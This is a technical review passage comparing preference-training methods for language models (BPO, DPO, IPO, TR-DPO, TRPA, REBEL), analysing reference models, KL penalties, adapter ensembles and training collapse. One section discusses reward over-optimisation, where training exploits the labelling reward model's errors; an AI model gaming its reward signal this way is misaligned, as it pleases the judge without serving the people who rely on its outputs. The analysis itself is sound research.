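The result rules out the idea that any sufficiently good model would have worked as well as BPO's moving reference. It doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' further conclusion that the gain comes from limiting divergence from the behaviour model. The new reference was fixed, like the old one, so in both baselines the loss pulled the trained model towards one distant model, with $\beta=0.1$, throughout the run. The absence of this pull in BPO explains the ablation just as well.

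The quality of the reference may matter more in offline training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises experiments by Liu et al. on offline DPO with Mistral 7B. A stronger reference that was compatible with the trained model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.25 to 20.25, while an incompatible one, Llama 3, gave poor results.

### Were the BPO runs closer to the behaviour model?

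In a fully on-policy run, the trained model is never more than one gradient step from the behaviour model, whichever reference model the loss uses. BPO and on-policy DPO therefore stay about equally close to the behaviour model. The difference is that on-policy DPO also pulls the trained model towards the starting model.

Because every margin is zero, BPO's reference has no influence in these runs, provided each of the five adapters has its own reference copy. Deleting the reference from the loss and weighting all pairs equally would produce exactly the same updates.

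The main table thus compares training without a penalty to training with a penalty of one particular strength. The natural control would be a weaker penalty in the baseline, but Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in every run. The omission is serious because, apart from the size of the steps, on-policy DPO with a fixed reference turns into on-policy BPO as $\beta$ approaches zero. Take again a pair with a margin of 20 over the starting model, to which BPO gives a weight of 0.5. With the starting model as the reference, the weight depends on $\beta$:

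| $\beta$ | Weight with a fixed reference, $\sigma(-20\beta)$ | Share of BPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.495 | 99% |

The gradient also contains a factor of $\beta$, but it is the same for every pair, and a higher learning rate or an optimiser such as Adam can compensate for it. IPO and SLiC also weight every pair equally when $\beta$ is small enough, because IPO's target margin of $1/(2\beta)$ and SLiC's cut-off of $1/\beta$ become too large to reach.

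A small enough $\beta$ must therefore close the gap between the baseline and BPO, but nobody knows how small it has to be. If 0.05 were enough, the TL;DR result would largely reflect a poor setting for the baseline. If the gap closed only when the penalty had almost vanished, the result would be evidence that a fixed reference hurts on-policy training at any useful strength. An intermediate value might also beat BPO. In the offline experiments that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes, weakening the constraint with the original reference still in place raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.36 to 16.25, and weakening it further lowered the score.

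The baseline, DPO with a fixed reference, may also have learned more slowly. As its margins grow, it gives less weight to pairs that agree with earlier training, while BPO continues to give them full weight. All methods used the same number of updates and learning rate. A longer run, or one with a higher learning rate, would show whether BPO produces a better model or reaches a similar one sooner.

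With fewer annotation phases, the loss restrains the model, so closeness to the behaviour model could contribute to the gains. But in the sweep over $F$, win rates were highest when each phase had a single update and the pull towards the behaviour model disappeared. The benefit of fresher answers must therefore have outweighed any benefit from the pull.

Offline DPO on the starting model's own answers is the same as BPO with a single phase, yet on-policy BPO beats it by 17.5 points on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues themselves point out that matching the reference to the behaviour model achieves little if the answers are old.

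### One reward model as labeller and judge

RM-deberta labelled the preferred answers during training and then judged which models had won. If it gives higher scores to answers that open by restating the question, its labels will train the models to do this, and the evaluation will count the change as an improvement. Tang and colleagues could see over-optimisation in their runs because they used a separate judge, but an evaluation with RM-deberta can't detect over-optimisation caused by RM-deberta's own errors.

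Using the same judge for every method doesn't remove the problem, because a method that lets the model move further from its starting point can exploit the judge's mistakes more. On-policy BPO has no penalty on that distance. Xu and colleagues don't report KL divergences or answer lengths, which would help to show whether this happened.

They used a reward model so that others could reproduce the experiments, and they chose one that had learned from human comparisons on all three tasks. Their design is also reasonable for the narrower question of how well each method satisfies a consistent labeller with about 10,000 labels, if RM-deberta's preferences count as the truth. BPO does this better than the two baselines at the settings tested. The experiments don't show whether people would prefer BPO's answers, because no human judged them.

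The paper compares the methods' outputs on only one prompt, which asks what urgent care is for. Offline DPO gives a reasonable paragraph, then generates a new question and starts to repeat itself. On-policy DPO lists ten uses in a few words each, while BPO lists five in full sentences that all begin with the same five words. Xu and colleagues prefer BPO's answer because it mentions both minor problems and the need for immediate attention. Another reader might prefer the longer list, and a single example can't show whether RM-deberta rewards repeated openings.

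Model size is a further limit. Gemma-2B was small even in 2024, and the team trained only LoRA adapters on it. Their experiments don't show how the gain changes with scale.

### Independent tests

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of BPO's main comparison. But several later experiments change the reference during preference training, and some use a better judge.

The closest study is *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. Training ran for three rounds, each on answers from recent versions of the model. The preferred answer in each pair was one that reached the correct result, and success was measured by accuracy on test problems, so there was no reward model to exploit. The loss was a version of DPO that excludes the interpreter's output.

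| Reference | KL coefficient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting model throughout | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Latest model, updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Latest model, updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Latest model, updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

Updating the reference added 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 3.2 on the harder MATH. Like Xu and colleagues, the team tried only one coefficient with the fixed reference. By the $\beta/k$ rule, three completed rounds at 0.1 have the same optimum as a fixed-reference run at about 0.033, which would have been the fairer baseline.

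Part of the difference may also be noise. In the first round the two methods should be identical, since the latest model is still the starting model. Yet the run with the updated reference scored 81.5% and 49.1% after that round, already higher than the fixed-reference run's final scores. Either the fixed-reference run got worse in later rounds, or separate runs can differ by a point or more.

The three rows with an updated reference are the most direct evidence that closeness matters, because they vary how tightly each round holds the model to the previous round's model. The loosest setting produced the largest improvement in the first round, then fell behind. The team thinks the model lost diversity and so produced less useful answers to learn from. With the tightest setting, the model improved too slowly. The moderate setting worked best, though the differences are only one or two points.

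An exact match between the reference and behaviour models mattered less. By default, a third of the sampled answers came from the previous round's model. When all of them came from the latest model, which was also the reference, accuracy fell to 83.1% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH. The team's explanation for the gain from updating the reference is nearly the opposite of BPO's. They suspect that updating helps because it lets the model move further from its starting point to optimise an accurate reward. The two explanations are compatible, since short steps can add up to a long distance, but they imply different limits on the total distance.

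Lanchantin and colleagues tested a moving reference on an 8-billion-parameter model, without BPO's ensemble. In their online DPO runs on mathematics, answer length collapsed and reward on validation problems fell when the reference stayed fixed. Copying the trained model into the reference prevented this. At the start of training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, and the unstable run went on to produce extremely short answers. The result favours a moving reference, but the published evidence consists of training curves, and faster training also made the collapse more likely.

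Other runs by the same team suggest that a fixed reference can work if the penalty is weak. Their successful online runs on general requests kept the starting model as the reference with $\beta=0.01$, a tenth of the value they used for mathematics. On mathematics, GRPO with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.001 solved 58.1% of Math500 problems, compared with 58.7% for online DPO with a moving reference. Neither comparison changes only the coefficient, so they do not replace the missing control.

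*TPMM-DPO* uses different models to label and judge answers, but it has no run with a fixed starting model as the reference. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained for three rounds, the first on an existing dataset and the other two on its own answers. UltraRM-13B labelled those answers, and GPT-4.1-nano compared each round's model with the starting model. With 10% of the labels reversed at random and the latest model as the reference, the win rate rose from 56.8% in the first round to 61.5% in the second, then fell to 59.7% in the third. UltraRM-13B's scores also fell in the third round. With a weighted average of the latest and earlier models as the reference, the final win rate was 68.4%. Without reversed labels, the final win rates were 63.9% with the latest model as the reference and 70.8% with the average. The averaged model did not write any of the answers, so the behaviour model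 was not the best reference in these experiments.

The results of Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets alone do little for DPO. On TL;DR, they compared ordinary offline DPO with a version that resets the reference periodically but collects no new answers:

| Model | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% |
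| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% |

In their reinforcement learning runs, resets helped on TL;DR but brought no consistent gain on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. For AlpacaFarm, they trained Qwen models, tuned the penalty strength separately for each method, and used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. With a fixed reference, the win rates were 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With resets, they were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%.

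## Why can training with a moving reference collapse, and what steadies it?

BPO achieved its highest win rates when it renewed the reference at every update, but this setting can also make training collapse. When Xu and colleagues trained a single LoRA adapter this way, the model's answers got worse early in the run. They avoided this by training five adapters and merging them, so all of BPO's reported gains depend on doing so.

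Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers and $r=16$, the developer trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, as *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) explains, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

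In fully on-policy BPO, the training loss doesn't show whether the model is improving or collapsing. Every margin is zero when the code computes the loss, so the DPO loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, at every update. To detect a collapse, the developer has to sample answers and check their quality.

### No fixed point to return to

One plausible explanation for the collapse, which Xu and colleagues did not test, is that nothing pulls the model back towards a fixed point. With one update per phase, the reference drops out of the gradient. Each update contains some random error because it uses a small batch of sampled answers, and these errors can add up. The labels may not correct them, because the judge only compares two answers from the same version of the model, and the label doesn't show when both have deteriorated equally.

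In a simple random walk, the typical total error after 625 updates is $\sqrt{625}=25$ times the error of one update. If a fixed reference removed 1% of the accumulated displacement at each update, the typical total would level off at about 7 times the error of one update.

Experiments with image generators support this interpretation. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and copied the trained model into the reference every 32, 64 or 128 updates. Frequent copying sharply reduced image quality, and with copies every 32 updates the model could no longer produce plausible images. The team solved this by freezing the reference once its estimated divergence from the original model passed a small threshold, without adding a constraint on the trained model itself.

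With this limit, the win rate against the original model averaged 76.8% over five automatic measures, compared with 69.4% for a fixed reference. Keeping the original reference and cutting the penalty coefficient to a fifth gave only 69.5%. This suggests that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty, although Kang and colleagues tried only one lower coefficient. BPO's experiments don't include a control with a fixed reference and a lower coefficient.

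Evidence from reinforcement learning gives more mixed support for a fixed reference. *CPGD* (2025) reports that almost all the methods it compared collapsed without a KL penalty towards the reference, and that PPO-style clipping alone did not reliably prevent this. Adding a penalty on policy drift did, so a fixed reference may be only one of several ways to prevent collapse.

### The moving average that failed

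Xu and colleagues also tried to steady a single adapter by making the reference change more slowly. After each update on TL;DR, they moved the reference's weights $\theta'$ a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the trained model's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta+(1-\tau)\theta'.$$

With $\tau=0$, the reference stays at the starting model. At rates of 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0001, quality fell within the first 40 updates. At 0.00001 and below, training looked almost the same as with a fixed reference. No tested rate both moved the reference noticeably and kept training stable.

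An analysis by Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, helps to explain why a moving average might not be enough. They study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards such an average. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the trained model and the average along one direction in weight space. In the notation above, their approximation is

$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\tau-\alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t+\alpha g,$$

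where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g$ the reward gradient and $\lambda$ a measure of how strongly this direction affects the model's outputs. If $g$ stays constant and the steps are not too large, the gap settles at $\alpha g/(\tau+\alpha\beta\lambda)$. From then on, each update moves the model by

$$\alpha g\cdot\frac{\tau}{\tau+\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

Suppose $\alpha\beta\lambda=0.01$. With a fixed reference, the model stops after moving as far as 100 unrestrained updates would take it. With a moving-average reference and $\tau=0.01$, the reference trails the model by 50 such updates, and the model keeps moving at half its unrestrained speed. Zhang and Ba also derive a stability condition, $\alpha\beta\lambda<2-\tau$ in every direction. This keeps the gap between the model and the reference bounded, but both can still drift away from the starting point together.

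The lack of a fixed point, however, explains at most part of the BPO results. After 40 updates, the starting weights still make up at least 99.6% of the average at $\tau=0.0001$, and 99.96% at $\tau=0.00001$. The two references are nearly identical, yet training collapsed with one and not with the other. Training a single adapter may therefore be fragile for other reasons.

Moving averages have also worked elsewhere. Zhang and Ba got their best results by updating the average every ten steps with $\tau=0.01$, or about 0.001 per step, which is one of the rates at which BPO collapsed. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions using a search engine, replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised their mean accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. TR-DPO's soft updates, also a moving average, work on offline data.

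Unlike BPO, Zhang and Ba use a reward that checks whether the final answer is correct, and they apply a separate KL penalty at every token. They found that training all the weights led to collapse without at least a small KL penalty. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving average with a penalty on whole answers, reached only 10.6% on the same search tasks. DPO's margin also uses the probabilities of whole answers, which may be one reason the moving average failed for BPO, but nobody has tested this.

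### Five adapters instead of one

The remedy that worked for Xu and colleagues was to train five adapters on the same frozen model and merge them linearly for use. If each has equal weight, the merged matrix is

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}B_iA_i.$$

*A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) calls this kind of combination LoRA averaging. The formula averages the products $B_iA_i$. Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately would give a different model, because it would multiply one adapter's $B$ by another's $A$.

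An ordinary ensemble runs several networks and averages their predictions, whereas merged adapters take no more compute to run than a single model. The adapters also add little memory. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which uses adapter ensembles, reports that each adapter increases the number of parameters by about 0.5–1.5%. Five would therefore add 2.5–7.5%.

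With five adapters, BPO trained without the early collapse. Ordinary online DPO also did better with more adapters, even though its reference stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues show both effects only as training curves. The improvement in online DPO suggests that the ensemble does more than compensate for a moving reference.

Averaging probably helps by cancelling random errors. The adapters start from different random values of $A$, so they can learn different things from the same pairs. If their errors were independent, averaging five adapters would divide the typical error by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The accumulated error in the earlier random walk would fall from 25 to about 11, but it would still reach 25 after five times as many updates. Errors common to all five adapters, such as those caused by RM-deberta's mistakes, don't cancel.

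Other explanations are possible, because the merged update can have five times the rank of a single adapter's and averaging may shorten the effective step. Too large a step can cause a collapse on its own. When Kang and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, their image model's average win rate fell to 24.4%. Xu and colleagues don't report results for a single adapter with five times the rank or for a lower learning rate, either of which would help to separate these explanations.

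### Label noise carried from round to round

Runs with only a few rounds can also deteriorate if, as *TPMM-DPO* warns, errors from wrong labels carry over when a model becomes the next reference. The earlier formula for several completed phases assumed a constant reward. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* gives a version for $N$ rounds in which the labels of each round $t$ imply their own reward, $r_t$:

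$$\pi_N(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{N}r_t(x,y)\Big).$$

An error in $r_1$ stays in the sum however good the later labels are. If the reference were fixed and the last round reached its optimum, the final policy would depend only on that round's labels.

But the formula also shows that random noise alone shouldn't make later rounds worse. Over $N$ rounds, the correct part of the reward grows as $N$, while the sum of independent errors grows only as $\sqrt N$. For the model to get worse, the errors must repeat from round to round, or the rounds must fall short of their optimum.

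*TPMM-DPO* tested this at five noise levels, including the 0% and 10% already described. The figures are again win rates against the starting model:

| Labels reversed | Latest model as reference, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Merged reference, rounds 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 / 62.0 / 63.9% | 66.1 / 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8 / 61.5 / 59.7% | 62.9 / 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0 / 55.4 / 53.2% | 57.4 / 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6 / 50.1 / 49.0% | 51.3 / 50.1% |
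| 70% | 49.2 / 46.7 / 42.8% | 48.5 / 46.4% |

The paper attributes the decline at 70% to accumulating noise, but a simpler explanation is that most of the labels are reversed, so each round trains the model to write worse answers. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The rows for 10% and 30% are better evidence of accumulating noise, because the labels there still favour the better answer on average, yet the third round lowered the win rate. At 10% the fall was only 1.8 points, close to the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

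The merged reference is a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far:

$$\theta^*=\sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad a=\mathrm{softmax}(w).$$

The softmax makes the weights $a_t$ positive and makes them add up to 1. The method freezes the earlier models and trains only the few numbers in $w$, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]-\lambda_H H(a).$$

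Minimising the first term makes the merged model favour preferred answers. The second term rewards high entropy $H(a)$, which spreads the weight over several models.

With 10% of labels reversed and no entropy term, one model received nearly all the weight and the final win rate was 63.0%. The best setting, $\lambda_H=0.1$, gave 68.4%. Setting $\lambda_H=0.5$ made the weights almost equal and gave 64.8%, and a plain average gave 63.7%. *rDPO*, which instead corrects the loss for the rate of reversed labels, reached 65.9%.

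Merging also raised the final win rate by 6.9 points when no labels were reversed, compared with 8.7 points at 10% noise and 5.7 at 30%. Most of the benefit therefore can't come from cancelling the effects of reversed labels. It may come from keeping earlier models in the reference. If the average includes the starting model, as the paper's numbering suggests, the softmax always gives that model some weight. The merged reference then stays partly tied to a fixed model, unlike a copy of the latest model.

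### Clipping the change directly

Another approach is to limit how much each update can change the model, as PPO does. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, bring PPO's probability ratio into the DPO loss. Before training on each batch, their method, P²O, saves a copy of the trained model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then takes several gradient steps on the same pairs. With $s(y)$ again the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference, the new margin is

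$$\tilde m=\beta\big[\rho_w\,s(y_w)-\rho_l\,s(y_l)\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A second version, $\tilde m_{\text{clip}}$, restricts both ratios to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The loss uses whichever margin is smaller and adds a penalty towards the starting model:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\min(\tilde m,\tilde m_{\text{clip}})\big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

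The main setting, $\varepsilon=0.15$, is a tight limit for whole answers. An answer reaches the upper limit once its log-probability has risen by 0.14, whereas the target margin in IPO with $\beta=0.1$ is 5.

Clipping has a weaker effect in P²O than in PPO. PPO multiplies the ratio by a fixed score, so a clipped ratio leaves no gradient. In P²O, $s(y_w)$ also depends on the trained model, so training still raises the preferred answer's probability after $\rho_w$ passes 1.15, with the multiplier fixed at 1.15. Liu and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't support their description of such pairs as contributing no gradient.

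Their ablations fit this reading. On a small GPT-2 model with clipping, three steps per batch gave an accuracy of about 0.56, but with five steps the KL divergence rose above 60 and accuracy collapsed. Removing the clipping at three steps raised the divergence from about 0.8 to 61. Liu and colleagues conclude that clipping is essential, yet ordinary DPO, which has neither ratios nor clipping, ended with a divergence of only 1.1. Clipping may therefore mostly control an instability that the ratios introduce. *CPGD* also warns that ratios in a loss can add a lot of variance.

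The evidence on quality is limited. Liu and colleagues used 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from each dataset, and measured how often the model ranked a pair correctly, without judging any generated answers. On Orca, a reasoning dataset, P²O beat DPO by 0.85 to 0.80 with the smallest model, but lost by 0.63 to 0.77 with GPT-2-medium and by 0.73 to 0.80 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

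The saved copy in P²O limits how fast the trained model changes, but unlike BPO's behaviour model, it didn't generate the answers, which come from a fixed dataset. The ratios therefore measure change only on those answers, and the model can change on other answers without affecting the ratios. Also unlike BPO, P²O keeps the starting model as a fixed reference.

Clipping would not prevent the collapse in fully on-policy BPO either, because it has no effect on the first update after a copy, and BPO makes a new copy after every update. It could help only in runs that take several updates between copies.

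## Where else can the reference be placed?

In BPO, one copy of the model both writes the answers and serves as the reference, but different copies could fill these roles. A developer can change the reference while keeping the answers fixed, refresh the answers while keeping the reference fixed, or keep the model close to two references at once. Researchers have tried all three, and their results help to show whether the reference has to be the model that wrote the answers or just a recent version.

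### Moving the reference on fixed data

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, train on an ordinary offline dataset and move only the reference. Their method, TR-DPO (the TR stands for trust region), has two versions. The soft update shifts the reference's weights part of the way towards the trained model's after every update:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

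The hard update copies the trained model into the reference every $\tau$ updates and keeps the reference fixed in between. (Here $\tau$ is a number of updates, but in BPO's moving average it was the rate, which is called $\alpha$ here.) The same rules turn IPO into TR-IPO, and KTO, a loss that learns from single answers marked good or bad, into TR-KTO.

The motive is a problem that appears during DPO training, when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often fall together. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, which nobody has labelled. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this is hard to reverse because the loss becomes flat as the margin grows. The second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

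$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The TR-DPO paper used $\beta=0.05$ for DPO on Pythia models. At that value, the curvature of the DPO loss falls from $0.25\beta^2$ at a margin of 0 to $0.018\beta^2$ at a margin of 80, a drop to about 7% of its initial value. Moving the reference to the trained model returns the margin to 0 and restores the curvature. In the paper's toy problem, run with 100 random seeds, DPO shifted probability to answers outside the dataset, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of such answers.

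The explanation is incomplete. A reset changes how hard DPO pushes on a pair's margin but not in which direction, so it can't by itself make the preferred answer more likely again. The IPO loss is quadratic in the margin, so its second derivative never shrinks, yet IPO had the largest gain in their experiments.

They chose the settings by training Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR and on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. Soft updates worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, and hard updates improved as $\tau$ rose from 64 to 512.

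These settings produce references of very different ages. With $\alpha=0.6$, the reference is on average less than one update behind the trained model, so margins stay near zero and every pair keeps nearly its full weight. With $\tau=512$, it is on average about 256 updates behind. Since $\tau=64$ did worse than $\tau=512$, the reference's age can't be the only thing that matters. Copying the model at every update made BPO collapse with a single adapter, and the soft setting is close to doing that. TR-DPO may have avoided collapse because its answers are fixed and don't get worse when the model does.

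The gains on Pythia were uneven. Across three losses, three model sizes, two datasets and two kinds of update, the moving reference won more comparisons than it lost in 25 of 36 cases. Hard updates lost in 3 of their 18 cases and soft updates in 8. With 6.9 billion parameters, soft TR-DPO lost to DPO on both datasets. The paper's headline gains for that size on TL;DR are wins minus losses with hard updates: 8.4 points for DPO (49.4% wins against 41.0% losses), 14.3 for IPO and 15 for KTO. Ackermann and colleagues later found almost no gain from resets on offline data.

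The results were stronger on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where the settings were $\alpha=0.8$ and $\tau=32$. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| | IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| | KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
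| | IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| | KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so part of the gain could come from small differences between the two sets of training runs. On Arena-Hard, the Instruct model trained with DPO scored 32.6% with a fixed reference and 32.4% with hard updates.

The Instruct rows are directly relevant to BPO's rule. Llama-3-Instruct generated the answers for those runs, so the fixed reference was also the behaviour model. When the reference moved, it no longer matched the behaviour model, but the AlpacaEval scores still rose with all three losses.

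### Changing the sampler instead

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference fixed and instead changes which model generates the answers. In online IPO, the current model generates both answers, and a separate preference model estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other.

Offline IPO has a fixed opponent. With $\mu$ as the behaviour model, its optimum is

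$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to an answer from $\mu$. In online IPO the opponent is the model itself, so training can settle only at a model that satisfies the same equation with $\pi^*$ in place of $\mu$. Such a model is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. Each player's score is its chance of being preferred, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference, plus $\beta$ times its opponent's. At the equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its answers alone. The fixed-reference IPO step derived earlier is a step of self-play in this game, with the model playing against a frozen copy of itself.

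The difference from offline IPO appears when preferences are cyclic. Suppose judges always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$. If the behaviour model writes A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, then against that model's responses C wins 85% of comparisons, A 50% and B 15%. Offline IPO therefore produces a model that writes C about 97% of the time, and this model loses almost every comparison with one that always writes B. The equilibrium of the game is an equal mixture of A, B and C, which no opponent can beat more than half the time.

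IPO-MD, the second method in the paper, keeps the sampler partly tied to the reference. Both answers come from a geometric mixture of the two models,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is online IPO, and with $\gamma=1$ the reference generates every answer. If the trained model splits 90% to 10% between two answers and the reference splits evenly, a mixture with $\gamma=0.25$ splits about 84% to 16%. Normalising the mixture over whole answers is infeasible, so in practice the method mixes the two models' scores for each next token, which gives a somewhat different distribution. When training converges, the mixture is the equilibrium of the original game with the penalty raised from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-\gamma)$.

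Calandriello and colleagues tested the methods on summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter trained model, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the judge. They tried five values of $\beta$ for each preference method, kept the best checkpoint, and repeated the best setting with three seeds:

| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
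| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Nash-MD-PG is an earlier policy-gradient method with the same equilibrium as IPO-MD. The comparisons with reinforcement learning are biased in favour of the other methods, because the team picked those methods' checkpoints by how well they beat one fixed reinforcement learning checkpoint. Between the two new methods, online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons against IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so mixing the reference into the sampler brought no measurable benefit. Larger values of $\beta$ also hurt IPO sooner than DPO, as expected from the stronger pull of its squared loss. The experiment shows how much the loss can matter in online training, but not whether the reference should move, because every method used a fixed reference.

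### Two anchors in one loss

Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, bring the double restraint of RLHF with PPO to preference training. Their method, TRPA, minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRPA}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(y_w)\,m\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is a DPO loss with a fixed reference. The second penalises divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the recent version of the model that generated the answers. This divergence is an average over $\pi_{\text{old}}$'s answers, so the batch already sampled is enough to estimate it, and its gradient makes those answers more likely. Like PPO's clipping, the penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling.

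TRPA uses rules instead of a human judge to sort answers into four levels, from badly formatted to correct, and builds preference pairs from answers at different levels. The coefficient $\beta(y_w)$ is larger when the preferred answer is fully correct.

Su and colleagues argue that ordinary online DPO does not aim at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Calandriello and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion under the Bradley–Terry model. They disagree because they take the gradient differently. Su and colleagues' proof differentiates through the sampling of the answers as well as through the loss. In practice, online DPO treats sampled answers as fixed data, and its update then does vanish at that optimum. TRPA also treats its batch as fixed, so the criticism is not a good reason to prefer it. Su and colleagues' better argument is a bound like TRPO's, which limits how much the loss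 can rise when the new model's answers replace the old model's. However, the bound contains the square root of the largest KL divergence over prompts, while the loss uses the average divergence.

On logic puzzles about who is lying, TRPA raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.1% to 93.8%. On puzzles with eight people, more than any in the training set, accuracy rose from 1% to 86%. The model's final accuracy was also higher than that of a model trained with GRPO. When Su and colleagues removed the extra weight on correct answers, TRPA's final accuracy fell below GRPO's, so the second anchor alone doesn't explain the result. The advantage they report over online DPO is shorter answers during training.

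### A new reference for every batch

Other methods follow BPO's arrangement but replace its win-or-lose labels with numerical rewards. *REBEL* (2024) turns reinforcement learning into a series of regression problems, each on newly collected data. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, a recent copy $\pi_\beta$ writes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and the model then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\beta\big[s(y)-s(y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2\Big],$$

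where $s$ is the change in log-probability from that copy. If the rewards differ by 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, the target margin is 2. IPO's target would be 5 for any pair with a single label, however close the two answers are in quality, so REBEL makes use of information that a bare preference throws away. The original method allows the second answer to come from another model, such as the starting model, but its language experiments took both from the current one.

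Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) also uses the current model as the reference for each batch, but it is meant for general preferences, including circular ones like those among A, B and C. Unlike online IPO, it has no permanent pull towards the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that methods with a Nash objective involve updating the reference and need samples from the model, so they don't transfer to offline data.

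The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models use a single-answer relative of REBEL:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Kimi}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\Big[\big(\beta\,s(y)-[r(x,y)-\bar r(x)]\big)^2\Big],$$

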